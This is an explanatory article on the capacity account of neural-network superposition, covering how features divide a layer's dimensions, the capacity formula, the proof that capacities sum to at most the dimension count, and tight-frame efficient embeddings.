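# How neural networks divide limited dimensions among features: capacity allocation as a convex optimization problem

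## What question does the capacity account answer?

A neural network layer with D neurons turns each input into a list of D numbers, one per neuron, which is a point in a D-dimensional space. Researchers who study the inner workings of trained networks suspect that a layer often carries information about many more than D properties of the input. The capacity account is one theory of how so many properties fit. It assigns each property a share of a dimension, from none to a whole one, and answers the question of which shares would make the network's errors as small as possible.

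Such a property is usually called a feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Features are hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and used the one in which a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular. Toy models avoid the difficulty because the researcher generates the inputs. Each input is a list of N numbers, x_1 to x_N, and each number is defined to be a feature.

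### Two features in two dimensions, then three

The output of a layer with two neurons is a point on a plane, with the first neuron's value on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. Each feature has an embedding vector, an arrow on this plane that determines how the feature's value enters the layer. If two features have values x_1 and x_2 and embedding vectors w_1 and w_2, the layer's output is h = x_1w_1 + x_2w_2. The embedding vectors are the columns of a weight matrix W, so we can also write this as h = Wx.

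The simplest arrangement puts w_1 along the first axis and w_2 along the second, both with length 1, so each neuron holds the value of one feature. We read a feature back by taking the dot product of h with its embedding vector (multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results). An input with x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0 gives readings of 1 and 0, which match the input exactly.

With a third feature and still only one sheet of paper, the three arrows cannot all be at right angles to one another, so some must overlap. The most even arrangement sets three arrows of length 1 at 120° to each other, which gives any two of them a dot product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The last two should be zero. This error is called interference, and it arises because the embedding vectors of different features overlap. Superposition means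 representing features along directions that are not orthogonal (at right angles), so that they share dimensions.

If feature values are never negative, this is easy to fix. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, turns the readings into 1, 0 and 0. Shi and colleagues point out that recovery is then exact for three features in two dimensions, provided that only one is active at a time. With two features active at value 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the right features appear at half their strength. With all three active at the same value, the arrows cancel and h is zero, so no later part of the network can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

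How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. The activation probability p is the probability that a feature is non-zero, and a feature with a small p is sparse. If the three features are independent and p is 0.05, only about 5% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, compared with 57% when p is 0.5. Sparse features can therefore share dimensions with little added loss.

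### Why one neuron responds to several features

A neuron that responds to a single feature is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network harder to interpret, because a high value on one could mean any of several things. In the ideal image classifier that Elhage and colleagues describe, each neuron would fire for only one visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some neurons in real networks behave like this, but they seem to be rare in large language models.

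Two geometric arrangements produce polysemantic neurons, and they are easy to confuse. One of them, rotation, is harmless. In the earlier example of two features on two axes, turning both arrows by 45° makes w_1 (0.71, 0.71) and w_2 (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons respond to both features. The arrows are still at right angles, and the dot products are still 1 and 0 for an input with only the first feature active. The layer has therefore lost no information, and turning the arrows back by 45° restores one feature per neuron.

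Rotating the axes cannot remove overlap between features. If three features are unit vectors at 120° to each other in a plane, the dot product of any two stays at −1/2 under every rotation, so no choice of axes gives each feature its own axis. The neurons are polysemantic here because there are more features than dimensions.

The capacity account deals only with overlap between features. It uses the lengths of the embedding vectors and the dot products between them, which rotation doesn't change. A feature with a full dimension to itself can therefore sit on a single neuron, or it can lie at an angle to the neuron axes and show up in several. Which of these happens depends on other factors. For example, an activation function applied neuron by neuron makes the neuron axes special and somewhat favors features that line up with them. The account also leaves aside other sources of polysemantic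 neurons, such as the non-linear representations of features that *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions.

### The ReLU autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. Elhage and colleagues built a very small one to find out when superposition occurs. Their inputs reflect three assumptions about the features of real data: features are sparse, there are more of them than dimensions, and some matter more than others. Each x_i is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the N features into D dimensions and then computes

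x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The product WᵀWx is the list of dot-product readings from the three-arrow example, because the same matrix W writes features in and reads them out. The bias b lets the network output the average value of a feature it does not represent, and a negative bias can also remove small amounts of positive interference. Training minimises the loss, which here is the squared error (x_i − x′_i)² summed over features and inputs, with each feature's error multiplied by its importance I_i.

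If one removes the ReLU, superposition disappears. For this linear version, with suitable inputs, the loss behaves like

Σ_i I_i(1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j(w_j · w_i)².

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their embedding vectors overlap. A linear network can't lower its loss by representing more features than its D dimensions, so it keeps the D most important features and drops the others, however sparse they are. A ReLU changes this trade-off because negative interference doesn't add to the loss when only one feature is active.

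How a network represents five features of differing importance in two dimensions depends on the features' sparsity. When the features are dense, the network gives the two most important ones orthogonal directions and doesn't represent the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, it represents the four most important features as two pairs, and the embedding vectors within each pair point in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, and their embedding vectors form a pentagon.

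In an even smaller experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with one dimension for two features. They varied p and the importance of the second feature, with ten networks at each setting. The second feature was not represented, shared the dimension with the first, or had the dimension to itself. The boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp.

A short calculation shows where such boundaries come from. Shi and colleagues consider two independent features that equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the layer stores the first and outputs 0 for the second, it makes an error whenever the second is active, so the average squared error is p. If it places the two at opposite ends of the line (w_1 = 1 and w_2 = −1), the ReLU recovers either feature when it occurs alone, but the layer gets both wrong when they occur together, so the average error is 2p². Sharing is therefore better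 when p is below 1/2. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second a smaller importance I, the weighted error is p²(1 + I) with sharing and pI without it, so sharing is better when p is below I/(1 + I). For a second feature one tenth as important as the first, p must be below 1/11.

This picture is somewhat too simple even for two features. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published alongside their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the exact loss for the network without a bias and found another arrangement, with w_1 and w_2 both close to 0.71, when both features are important and often active. But the basic results hold up well. McGrath reproduced them, as did researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, and *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders (2026)* still uses an almost identical model.

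The capacity account addresses why some features get a full dimension, some get none, and others share. In a larger network with many equally important features, the average number of dimensions per feature tended to stay at 1 and at 1/2 as sparsity changed, rather than changing smoothly. Elhage and colleagues explained the sharp boundaries in the smallest cases by comparing the losses of a few natural arrangements, but with hundreds of features there are far too many arrangements to list. They also warned that it was very unclear what carries over from toy models to real networks.

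### Features on a budget

The capacity account tracks one number per feature, the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself, instead of comparing whole arrangements. This number is the feature's capacity, C_i, and it has an exact formula in terms of the embedding vectors. (The word has other meanings in this literature. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven, and several concern how much information one can recover from a layer, which C_i does not measure.) Each capacity lies between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most D.

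Finding the best capacities is then a constrained minimisation problem, in which we look for the capacities that give the lowest loss while staying within the limits on capacity. Without the ceiling of D on their total, the problem would be almost trivial, because every feature could have a full dimension. Once the capacities add up to D, giving one feature more capacity means giving another less.

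The shape of the loss determines how the competition between features for capacity ends. A function is convex, like a bowl, if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Convex functions are much easier to minimise, because any point lower than its surroundings is the lowest point overall. If the loss is a convex function of a feature's capacity, capacity also has diminishing returns, so the first slice reduces the loss by more than the last.

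Diminishing returns to capacity favour sharing it among features rather than giving it all to one, and increasing returns do the reverse. Suppose two features have one dimension to divide, and the loss is 2(1 − C_1)² + (1 − C_2)², so returns diminish for both. If the first feature gets the whole dimension, the loss is 1. If it gets two thirds and the second gets one third, the loss is about 0.67, the lowest possible. If the loss is 2(1 − C_1²) + (1 − C_2²) instead, returns increase. The same split then gives a loss of 2, and the best choice is to give the whole dimension to the first feature, for a loss of 1.

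Which case applies depends partly on the kurtosis of the feature's distribution. For a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, kurtosis is the mean of the fourth power of its values. It equals 3 for a Gaussian and is much larger for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally far from it.

### Origin and answer

The capacity account grew out of an attempt to replicate the autoencoder results. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2022, included comments from outside researchers. One of them, Kshitij Sachan, then an intern at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported that Redwood had reproduced many of the experiments and that the boundaries between outcomes looked quite different with different activation functions. Elhage and colleagues replied that Redwood's further analysis had significantly advanced their own understanding.

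That analysis appeared in October 2022 as *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, by Adam Scherlis, Sachan, Adam Jermyn, Joe Benton and Buck Shlegeris. It was a collaboration between Redwood and the Flatiron Institute. The group replaced the autoencoder with a model of neurons that square their input, whose loss they could minimise by hand. Readers reported errors in some formulas and figure labels, but the reader who gave the most detailed report said that none invalidated the conclusions. The group issued corrected versions, the latest in March 2025.

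When the division of dimensions minimizes the loss, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that holds a fraction of a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this amount as the feature reaches a full dimension. It gets none if even its first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less. In the quadratic model, features share dimensions only when the inputs have kurtosis above 3, and below that value each feature gets a full dimension or none.

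## How is a feature's share of a dimension measured?

A feature's share of a dimension depends on how much its embedding vector overlaps with the embedding vectors of the other features. Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)².

The sum in the denominator runs over all N features, including feature i itself.

The formula is easiest to understand through the reading of feature i, the dot product of w_i with the layer's output h:

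w_i · h = Σ_j (w_i · w_j) x_j.

Every feature x_j enters this reading with the coefficient w_i · w_j. The coefficient of x_i is w_i · w_i, which is the squared length n_i of its embedding vector. All the other coefficients are interference. The numerator of C_i is the square of the coefficient of x_i, and the denominator adds up the squares of all the coefficients, so we can also write

C_i = n_i² / (n_i² + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j)²).

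Squaring the coefficients prevents positive and negative overlaps from cancelling.

### Range and invariances

The interference term in the denominator can't be negative, so C_i is never more than 1. It equals 1 exactly when the interference term is zero, meaning w_i is orthogonal to every other embedding vector. C_i is greater than 0 as long as w_i is nonzero.

If w_i is the zero vector, the formula gives 0/0, and Scherlis and colleagues set C_i to 0. This is the natural choice because multiplying w_i by a small factor ε multiplies its own term n_i² by ε⁴ but the interference term only by ε², so the capacity falls towards 0 as the vector gets shorter. The exception is a vector orthogonal to all the others, which has a capacity of 1 at any nonzero length. For example, if w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 0.001), both features have a full dimension, although the second barely affects the layer's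 output. Capacity measures how exclusively a feature occupies its direction, and n_i measures how strongly the layer represents it.

Many different weight matrices can have the same capacities. Rotating all the embedding vectors together doesn't change any capacity. Neither does multiplying the whole matrix W by a number c, because each dot product is multiplied by c², and the resulting factors of c⁴ in the numerator and denominator cancel. Reversing the direction of a single vector also has no effect, because the formula squares the dot products. But changing the length of one vector does change capacities if that vector overlaps with others.

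### Capacities of some simple arrangements

For embedding vectors of length 1, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between w_i and every vector, including itself. In the triangle, each of the other two vectors contributes (−1/2)² = 1/4. In a pentagon, the two vectors at 72° contribute about 0.095 each, and the two at 144° contribute about 0.655 each.

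| Arrangement of vectors of length 1 | Denominator | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal to all others | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite pair on a line | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle in a plane | 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Pentagon in a plane | 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 5/2 | 2/5 |
| Tetrahedron in three dimensions | 1 + 3(1/9) = 4/3 | 3/4 |

In each shared arrangement in the table, a feature's capacity is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, but this isn't true of every arrangement. For example, a triangle in a plane and an opposite pair on a line at right angles to that plane together place five features in three dimensions. Each feature in the triangle has a capacity of 2/3 and each in the pair has 1/2, rather than 3/5 each, because the two groups don't overlap. Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained to represent 400 equally important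 features in 30 dimensions. The capacities of individual features clustered at the fractions in the table and at 3/8, which belongs to an arrangement of eight features in three dimensions.

Vectors of unequal length divide a dimension unequally. Suppose two features share a single dimension and their embedding vectors are the numbers a and b. Then

C_1 = a⁴ / (a⁴ + a²b²) = a² / (a² + b²),

C_2 = b⁴ / (b⁴ + a²b²) = b² / (a² + b²).

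If a = 2 and b = 1, the first feature has 4/5 of the dimension and the second has 1/5. Both features lie on the same line, so here their lengths alone determine the split.

Small overlaps can also add up. A dot product of 0.1 between two vectors of length 1 corresponds to an angle of about 84°, which is close to orthogonal. A single overlap of this size reduces a feature's capacity only to 0.99. With 1,000 such overlaps, the denominator is 1 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 11, so the feature has just 1/11 of a dimension. Looking only at the largest overlap can therefore greatly overstate a feature's capacity.

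### The same quantity as feature dimensionality

Elhage and colleagues had already introduced this measure under the name feature dimensionality, in a slightly different form:

D_i = |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)².

Here ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1. They describe the numerator as the extent to which the layer represents the feature, and the denominator as the number of features that share its dimension. For an opposite pair, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

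Showing that the two definitions agree takes two steps. Substituting w_i/|w_i| for ŵ_i brings a factor of 1/|w_i|² out of the sum, and multiplying the top and bottom by |w_i|² then removes it:

D_i = |w_i|² / [(1/|w_i|²) Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²]

= |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)² = C_i.

The last equality holds because |w_i|⁴ is (w_i · w_i)².

The formula is easier to compute in matrix form. All the dot products are entries of the matrix M = WᵀW, so *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the formula as (M_ii)²/(M²)_ii. This is the square of each diagonal entry of M divided by the matching diagonal entry of M², the product of M with itself. For the triangle, the diagonal entries are 1 in M and 3/2 in M², which again gives 2/3.

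Leaving out the hat on ŵ_i changes the results. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, prints the formula with w_i instead. He applies it to three features with embedding vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶), and reports a value of 1 for the third even though its vector is almost zero. The correct formula gives about 2 × 10⁻¹². The same error may affect one of his experimental findings. In a network with 160 features and 20 dimensions, he reports a dimensionality of about 0.08 for every feature and an average squared length of about 1.40. If his code follows the printed formula, the true capacities are about 1.40 × 0.08 = 0.11, close to an equal share of 20/160 = 0.125. His advice to check a vector's length as well as its dimensionality is still sound, because a very short vector can have a capacity of 1 if it is orthogonal to the rest.

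### Capacity as a squared correlation

Capacity also has a statistical meaning. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated with one another, and that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Let y_i be the reading of feature i, which is the i-th entry of WᵀWx:

y_i = Σ_j (w_i · w_j) x_j.

The squared correlation between x_i and y_i is the square of their covariance, divided by the product of their variances. Because x_i is uncorrelated with the other features, only its own term contributes to the covariance:

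Cov(x_i, y_i) = w_i · w_i.

The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances, so

Var(y_i) = Σ_j (w_i · w_j)².

The variance of x_i is 1, and the squared correlation is therefore

(w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)² = C_i.

Scherlis and colleagues give this derivation in an appendix, where a misprint puts "(k−1)" in place of the covariance symbol in several lines.

A squared correlation is the fraction of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other explains. In the triangle, for example, the reading of the first feature is x_1 − x_2/2 − x_3/2. Its variance is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, of which x_1 contributes 1. The reading therefore explains two thirds of the variation in x_1, and the remaining third is lost to interference.

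This interpretation depends on the assumptions about the features, but the definition of capacity does not. Suppose an opposite pair shares one dimension, where x_1 has variance 1 and x_2 has variance 4. The reading of the first feature, x_1 − x_2, has variance 5, so its squared correlation with x_1 is 1/5. The squared correlation between the second feature's reading and x_2 is 4/5. Both capacities are still 1/2 because the embedding vectors haven't changed. Correlations between features would cause a similar mismatch.

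### Capacity and decoding

The squared correlation describes reading a feature by taking the dot product with its own embedding vector, but other decoders may do much better. Suppose two features have embedding vectors w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0.71, 0.71), which are 45° apart. Each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, but a linear decoder can recover both exactly. Dividing the second neuron's value by 0.71 gives x_2, and subtracting the second neuron's value from the first gives x_1. Scherlis and colleagues acknowledge that Wᵀ is not always the best readout. They suspect, without having checked the mathematics, that the best linear readout corresponds to an alternative definition of capacity, which would give each of these features a full dimension.

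Non-linear decoders widen the gap. In the earlier example from Shi and colleagues, two features with values of 0 or 1 lie at opposite ends of a line. The best linear decoder explains half of each feature's variance for every activation probability p, which matches the capacity of 1/2. A ReLU decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is about 95% when p is 0.05 and approaches 100% as the features become sparser.

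If one of the two vectors is reversed, both features have the embedding vector 1. Their capacities remain 1/2, but the layer's output is now x_1 + x_2. When the output is 1, exactly one of the features is active, and there is no way to know which. A short calculation shows that even the best possible decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are. Two arrangements with identical capacities can therefore differ greatly in how well a later layer could recover the features, so a capacity of 1/2 does not mean that half of a feature's information has survived.

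### Other meanings of capacity

Of the seven meanings of capacity that Shi and colleagues distinguish, two are especially easy to confuse with C_i.

Information-theoretic capacity measures how many different messages a layer could carry, usually in bits. It depends on numerical precision. If each of D neurons has a value between −R and R, and values must differ by at least δ for a later layer to distinguish them, the layer can carry at most D log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits. Two neurons with values between −1 and 1 and a precision of 0.01 can carry about 15 bits. Improving the precision to 0.001 raises this to about 22 bits but does not change C_i, which depends only on the embedding vectors.

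Sparse-recovery width is the number of dimensions a layer needs for a decoder to recover its features. It depends on s, the largest number of features that can be active at once. With suitable embedding vectors and a decoder that searches for sparse solutions, it is enough for the number of dimensions to be proportional to s log(N/s). According to results that Shi and colleagues review, a single linear decoder that works for every input with at most s active features needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as s². The formula for C_i includes neither s nor the type of decoder.

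*The Ball and the Box* (2026) uses "feature capacity" to mean the number of features that fit in a given number of dimensions, and finds that this number can grow exponentially with D/s when D is large enough relative to s. The sum of the C_i still cannot exceed D, so the shares become very small. If a layer with 1,000 dimensions represents a million features, the average C_i is at most 0.001. The features' values may still be recoverable when only a few features are active at a time.

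Capacity also doesn't show whether the network uses a feature, because the formula contains only W, the weights that write features into the layer. Suppose a feature has a neuron to itself, but every weight from that neuron to the next layer is zero. The feature's capacity is 1, but changing its value doesn't affect the network's output.

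## Why do the shares add up to at most the number of dimensions?

The capacities C_i of the N features add up to at most D, a limit called the capacity budget. This isn't obvious from the formula for C_i, which doesn't contain D and gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, a range that by itself would allow a total as large as N. The limit follows from the geometry of the embedding vectors alone, so it holds for every W, trained or untrained, regardless of the loss or the distribution of the inputs.

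Scherlis and colleagues proved the bound in 2022, and Ivanov and colleagues later gave a shorter proof using leverage scores. Each feature's capacity is at most its leverage score, and the leverage scores add up to the rank of W, which is the number of dimensions that the embedding vectors span. The rank can't exceed D, so the capacities add up to at most D.

### How crowded each direction is

The proof uses the frame operator F = WWᵀ, a D × D matrix. For any vector u of length 1,

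uᵀFu = Σ_j (w_j · u)².

This adds up the squared components of all the embedding vectors along u, so it measures how crowded that direction is. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, it is also the variance of the layer's output along u.

The vectors w_1 = (0.87, 0.5) and w_2 = (0.87, −0.5) have length 1 and are 60° apart. Each has a squared component of 3/4 along the horizontal axis and 1/4 along the vertical axis. F therefore has 3/2 and 1/2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the horizontal direction is three times as crowded as the vertical one.

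Every W has D perpendicular directions that play the role of these two axes. They are the eigenvectors of F, the directions in which multiplying by F only stretches or shrinks a vector. The factor λ_e by which F stretches eigenvector e is its eigenvalue, and it equals the crowding in that direction. Let q_e be the squared component of w_i along eigenvector e, so that the q_e add up to n_i. The denominator of C_i is then

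Σ_j (w_i · w_j)² = w_iᵀFw_i = Σ_e λ_e q_e,

and the capacity becomes

C_i = n_i² / Σ_e λ_e q_e.

A feature's capacity is its squared length divided by the average crowding of the directions it uses. In the 60° example, this average is (3/4)(3/2) + (1/4)(1/2) = 5/4, so each feature has a capacity of 0.8.

### The proof

The leverage score of feature i is

ℓ_i = w_iᵀF⁺w_i = Σ_e q_e/λ_e.

F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of F. It has the same eigenvectors, with 1/λ_e in place of each positive eigenvalue λ_e, and it leaves eigenvalues of zero at zero. The sum runs over the positive eigenvalues only, which loses nothing, because no embedding vector has a component in a direction with zero crowding. (Statisticians use the same quantity to measure how strongly a single data point can pull a fitted line towards itself.)

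The first step is to show that C_i ≤ ℓ_i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any two lists of numbers a_e and b_e satisfy

(Σ_e a_e b_e)² ≤ (Σ_e a_e²)(Σ_e b_e²).

We choose a_e = √(λ_e q_e) and b_e = √(q_e/λ_e). Their products are the q_e, which add up to n_i, so

n_i² ≤ (Σ_e λ_e q_e)(Σ_e q_e/λ_e) = (w_iᵀFw_i) ℓ_i.

Dividing both sides by w_iᵀFw_i gives C_i ≤ ℓ_i.

The second step is to add up the leverage scores. Along eigenvector e, the squared components of all the features add up to λ_e, and the leverage scores divide each of them by λ_e. Every direction with positive crowding therefore contributes exactly 1 to the total. In matrix notation,

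Σ_i ℓ_i = tr(WᵀF⁺W) = tr(F⁺WWᵀ) = tr(F⁺F) = rank(W),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Combining the two steps gives

Σ_i C_i ≤ Σ_i ℓ_i = rank(W) ≤ D.

One line in the published proof by Ivanov and colleagues divides n_i by the average of 1/λ_e instead of the average of λ_e, but this error doesn't affect the result.

Scherlis and colleagues gave a longer proof, using the N-dimensional space that has one axis per feature. For each feature i, they list the dot products of w_i with all N embedding vectors and scale the list to length 1. The square of its i-th entry is C_i. All N lists lie in a subspace of at most D dimensions. For any vector of length 1 in this subspace, the squared i-th entry is at most the squared length of the projection of the unit vector along the i-th axis onto the subspace. These squared lengths add up to the dimension of the subspace, so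 the C_i add up to at most D. The squared lengths are the leverage scores, so both proofs compare C_i with the i-th leverage score.

### Wasted capacity

The two vectors at 60° have a total capacity of 1.6, although they span two dimensions. Their leverage scores are both (3/4)/(3/2) + (1/4)/(1/2) = 1, which add up to 2. The total capacity is 0.4 lower because the vectors crowd one direction more than the other. Widening the angle to 90° would raise the total capacity to 2, and narrowing it until the vectors coincide would lower it to 1.

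The shares add up to at least 1 whenever W has a nonzero entry. Scherlis and colleagues state this lower limit without a proof, but it follows quickly from the formula above. A feature's average crowding is at most λ_max, the largest eigenvalue, so C_i ≥ n_i/λ_max. The n_i add up to the sum of all the eigenvalues, which is at least λ_max, so the total is at least 1.

Random vectors waste less capacity as their number grows. In D dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 have an average squared dot product of 1/D, so each of N such vectors has a capacity of about 1/(1 + (N − 1)/D). With 100 random vectors in 100 dimensions, the total is about 50. With 1,000 it is about 91, because that many vectors cover all directions almost equally. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, a total close to D is weak evidence that training arranged the vectors carefully. This matters for interpreting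 the 3,200 training runs in which Ivanov and colleagues measured totals near the bound.

### Embeddings that waste nothing

Scherlis and colleagues call W efficient if its capacities add up to exactly D. This requires C_i = ℓ_i for every nonzero embedding vector, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality must hold with equality each time. It does so only if the two lists are proportional, meaning that √(λ_e q_e) is the same multiple of √(q_e/λ_e) for every e. Wherever q_e is positive, λ_e must then have the same value. Each embedding vector therefore uses only directions that are equally crowded, and

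Fw_i = λw_i

for some number λ. The vectors at 60° fail this test, since each mixes a direction with crowding 3/2 and one with crowding 1/2.

Under this condition, features with different values of λ cannot interfere with one another, because F is symmetric and eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are orthogonal. Features with the same λ may also fall into groups that are orthogonal to each other. If we split the features into as many mutually orthogonal groups as possible, we get blocks, and features overlap only with others in the same block.

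Suppose block k spans D_k dimensions and its features share the eigenvalue λ_k. Vectors from other blocks contribute nothing to the crowding inside this subspace, so the block's own vectors must produce all of it:

Σ_{i in block k} w_i w_iᵀ = λ_k I,

where I is the identity matrix on the subspace. The block is equally crowded in every direction. Mathematicians call such a set of vectors a tight frame. According to *A generalized Schur-Horn theorem and optimal frame completions* (2014), tight frames are the ideal case for applications that have to cope with additive noise.

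The vectors in a tight frame needn't be balanced around the origin. Three arrows of length 1 at 0°, 60° and 120° all lie in the same half of the plane, but they form a tight frame. Reversing the middle arrow makes the three point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and reversing a vector doesn't change F.

Within a block, capacity is proportional to squared length. Since Fw_i = λ_k w_i, the denominator of C_i is λ_k n_i, and

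C_i = n_i² / (λ_k n_i) = n_i/λ_k.

The squared lengths in the block add up to λ_k D_k, the trace of λ_k I, so the capacities add up to D_k. If the N_k vectors in a block have equal length, each gets D_k/N_k of a dimension, which explains the fractions in simple arrangements such as the pentagon. Shares can still differ between blocks because λ can differ. For the triangle and the opposite pair in three dimensions, λ is 3/2 for the triangle and 2 for the pair, so their shares differ.

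The reverse also holds. If the features form mutually orthogonal tight frames that together span all D dimensions, the capacities add up to ΣD_k = D. Scherlis and colleagues show that every efficient W is a block-diagonal matrix, up to a rotation of the layer and a reordering of the features. Each block is √λ_k times a matrix whose rows are orthogonal and have length 1. (Their text prints λ_k without the square root, which would not give the relation n_i = λ_k C_i that they state next.)

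Efficiency doesn't fully determine a block's shape. Ivanov and colleagues point out that the eight corners of a cube can form a tight frame in three dimensions, and so can those of a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted by 45° relative to the opposite face. Each feature has a capacity of 3/8 in both shapes, but the angles between the features differ.

### One large block or many small ones

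An efficient embedding can divide its dimensions among blocks in several ways. At one extreme, every block contains a single feature. D features then have orthogonal embedding vectors of any nonzero lengths, and the rest have zero vectors, so all the capacities are 0 or 1. At the other extreme, all the features belong to one block and WWᵀ = λI.

One large block allows any division of capacity, but each vector's squared length must be proportional to its feature's capacity. If one feature has three times the capacity of another, its squared length must also be three times as large. Once the capacities are set, the only free choice is λ, which scales all the vectors together. As a feature gains capacity within the block, its vector grows longer and closer to orthogonal to the others. At a capacity of 1, the vector is fully orthogonal to the others and forms its own block, where its length can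 change without affecting any capacity. At a capacity of 0, the vector has zero length.

With many small blocks, the shares in each block must add up to a whole number, but each block has its own λ_k, so we can lengthen the vectors in one block without changing the other blocks.

Four features with shares 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 in two dimensions can form two opposite pairs, because 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 and 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The squared lengths are then in the ratio 7 : 3 in one pair and 6 : 4 in the other, and we can choose the overall size of each pair separately. The same shares can also come from a single block in the plane, with squared lengths in the ratio 7 : 3 : 6 : 4. But three features with shares 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 must form a single block, because no smaller group of these shares adds up to a whole number.

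This difference affects how easily we can interpret the neurons. With two opposite pairs, we can rotate the axes so that each pair lies on its own axis and each neuron responds to only two features. With a single block of four, at least one neuron responds to three or more features however we choose the axes. If both neurons responded to at most two, each feature would have to lie on one axis, and the block would split into two. More generally, we can rotate the axes so that each neuron responds only to features from one block, which means each neuron responds to few features when the blocks are small and usually to many when they are large.

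Both patterns appear in toy models. The autoencoders of Elhage and colleagues often form many small blocks when the features are equally important. In the quadratic model, Scherlis and colleagues find one large block containing all the features with fractional capacity. They suggest that the autoencoder's loss favours embedding lengths that a single large block would not allow, while the quadratic model's loss already favours lengths proportional to capacity. They expect that changing the architecture could alter the size of the blocks and so give some control over polysemanticity.

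To find the blocks in a given W, we can start with the eigenvectors of F. Reordering the features scrambles the entries of M = WᵀW but leaves F unchanged, which is why Ivanov and colleagues work with F. Its eigenvectors separate any blocks with different values of λ. If two blocks have the same λ, we can't distinguish them from one larger block using F alone, so we also need to check which features overlap.

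### Every division of the budget is possible

The bound rules out some divisions, but it doesn't show that the others can be achieved. Without that, the solution to the optimisation problem could be a division that no W produces. Scherlis and colleagues prove that for every list of N numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to D, there is a W with exactly those capacities.

We only need to consider a W with WWᵀ = I, which is a single tight frame with λ = 1 or several side by side. Its rows are orthogonal and have length 1, and each C_i equals n_i, the squared length of column i. We then need to find one whose columns have the required squared lengths. The proof uses two operations that change these squared lengths while preserving WWᵀ = I.

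The first operation splits one feature into two by a rotation. We add a column of zeros to W and rotate it together with the column w_i by an angle θ. This replaces w_i with two vectors along the same line, w_i cos θ and −w_i sin θ. Their squared lengths, n_i cos²θ and n_i sin²θ, add up to n_i, and we can choose θ to split n_i in any proportion. Together, the two new vectors contribute as much to WWᵀ as w_i did, so WWᵀ remains I.

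The other operation takes the complement. We extend W to an N × N matrix by adding N − D rows of length 1 that are orthogonal to the existing rows and to each other. Because the extended matrix is square and its rows are orthonormal, its columns also have length 1. Column i has squared length n_i in W, so the new rows form a matrix with squared column lengths 1 − n_i in N − D dimensions.

To see how the two operations combine, take the shares 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 in two dimensions. No two of them add up to 1 or less, so none of them can come from splitting a feature with a capacity of at most 1. Their complements, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, add up to 1 and need only one dimension. We start there with a single vector of length 1, split it into 0.5 and 0.5, and split one of the halves into 0.1 and 0.4. Apart from signs, this gives the row

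(√0.1, √0.4, √0.5) ≈ (0.316, 0.632, 0.707).

Next, we take the complement by finding two more rows of length 1, orthogonal to this one and to each other. One possible choice is

W ≈ [0.949, −0.211, −0.236; 0, 0.745, −0.667],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The squared lengths of the columns are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The squared dot products between different columns are 0.04, 0.05 and 0.2, so for the first feature C_1 = 0.81/(0.81 + 0.04 + 0.05) = 0.9, as required.

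The same procedure works for every list. If two entries add up to 1 or less, we merge them, solve the problem for the shorter list, and split the merged entry again. If every two entries add up to more than 1, then every two complements add up to less than 1, so we switch to the complements, merge two of them, solve the shorter problem, split the merged entry, and switch back. Each round shortens the list by one entry, until a single 0 or 1 is left.

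### A known theorem in new terms

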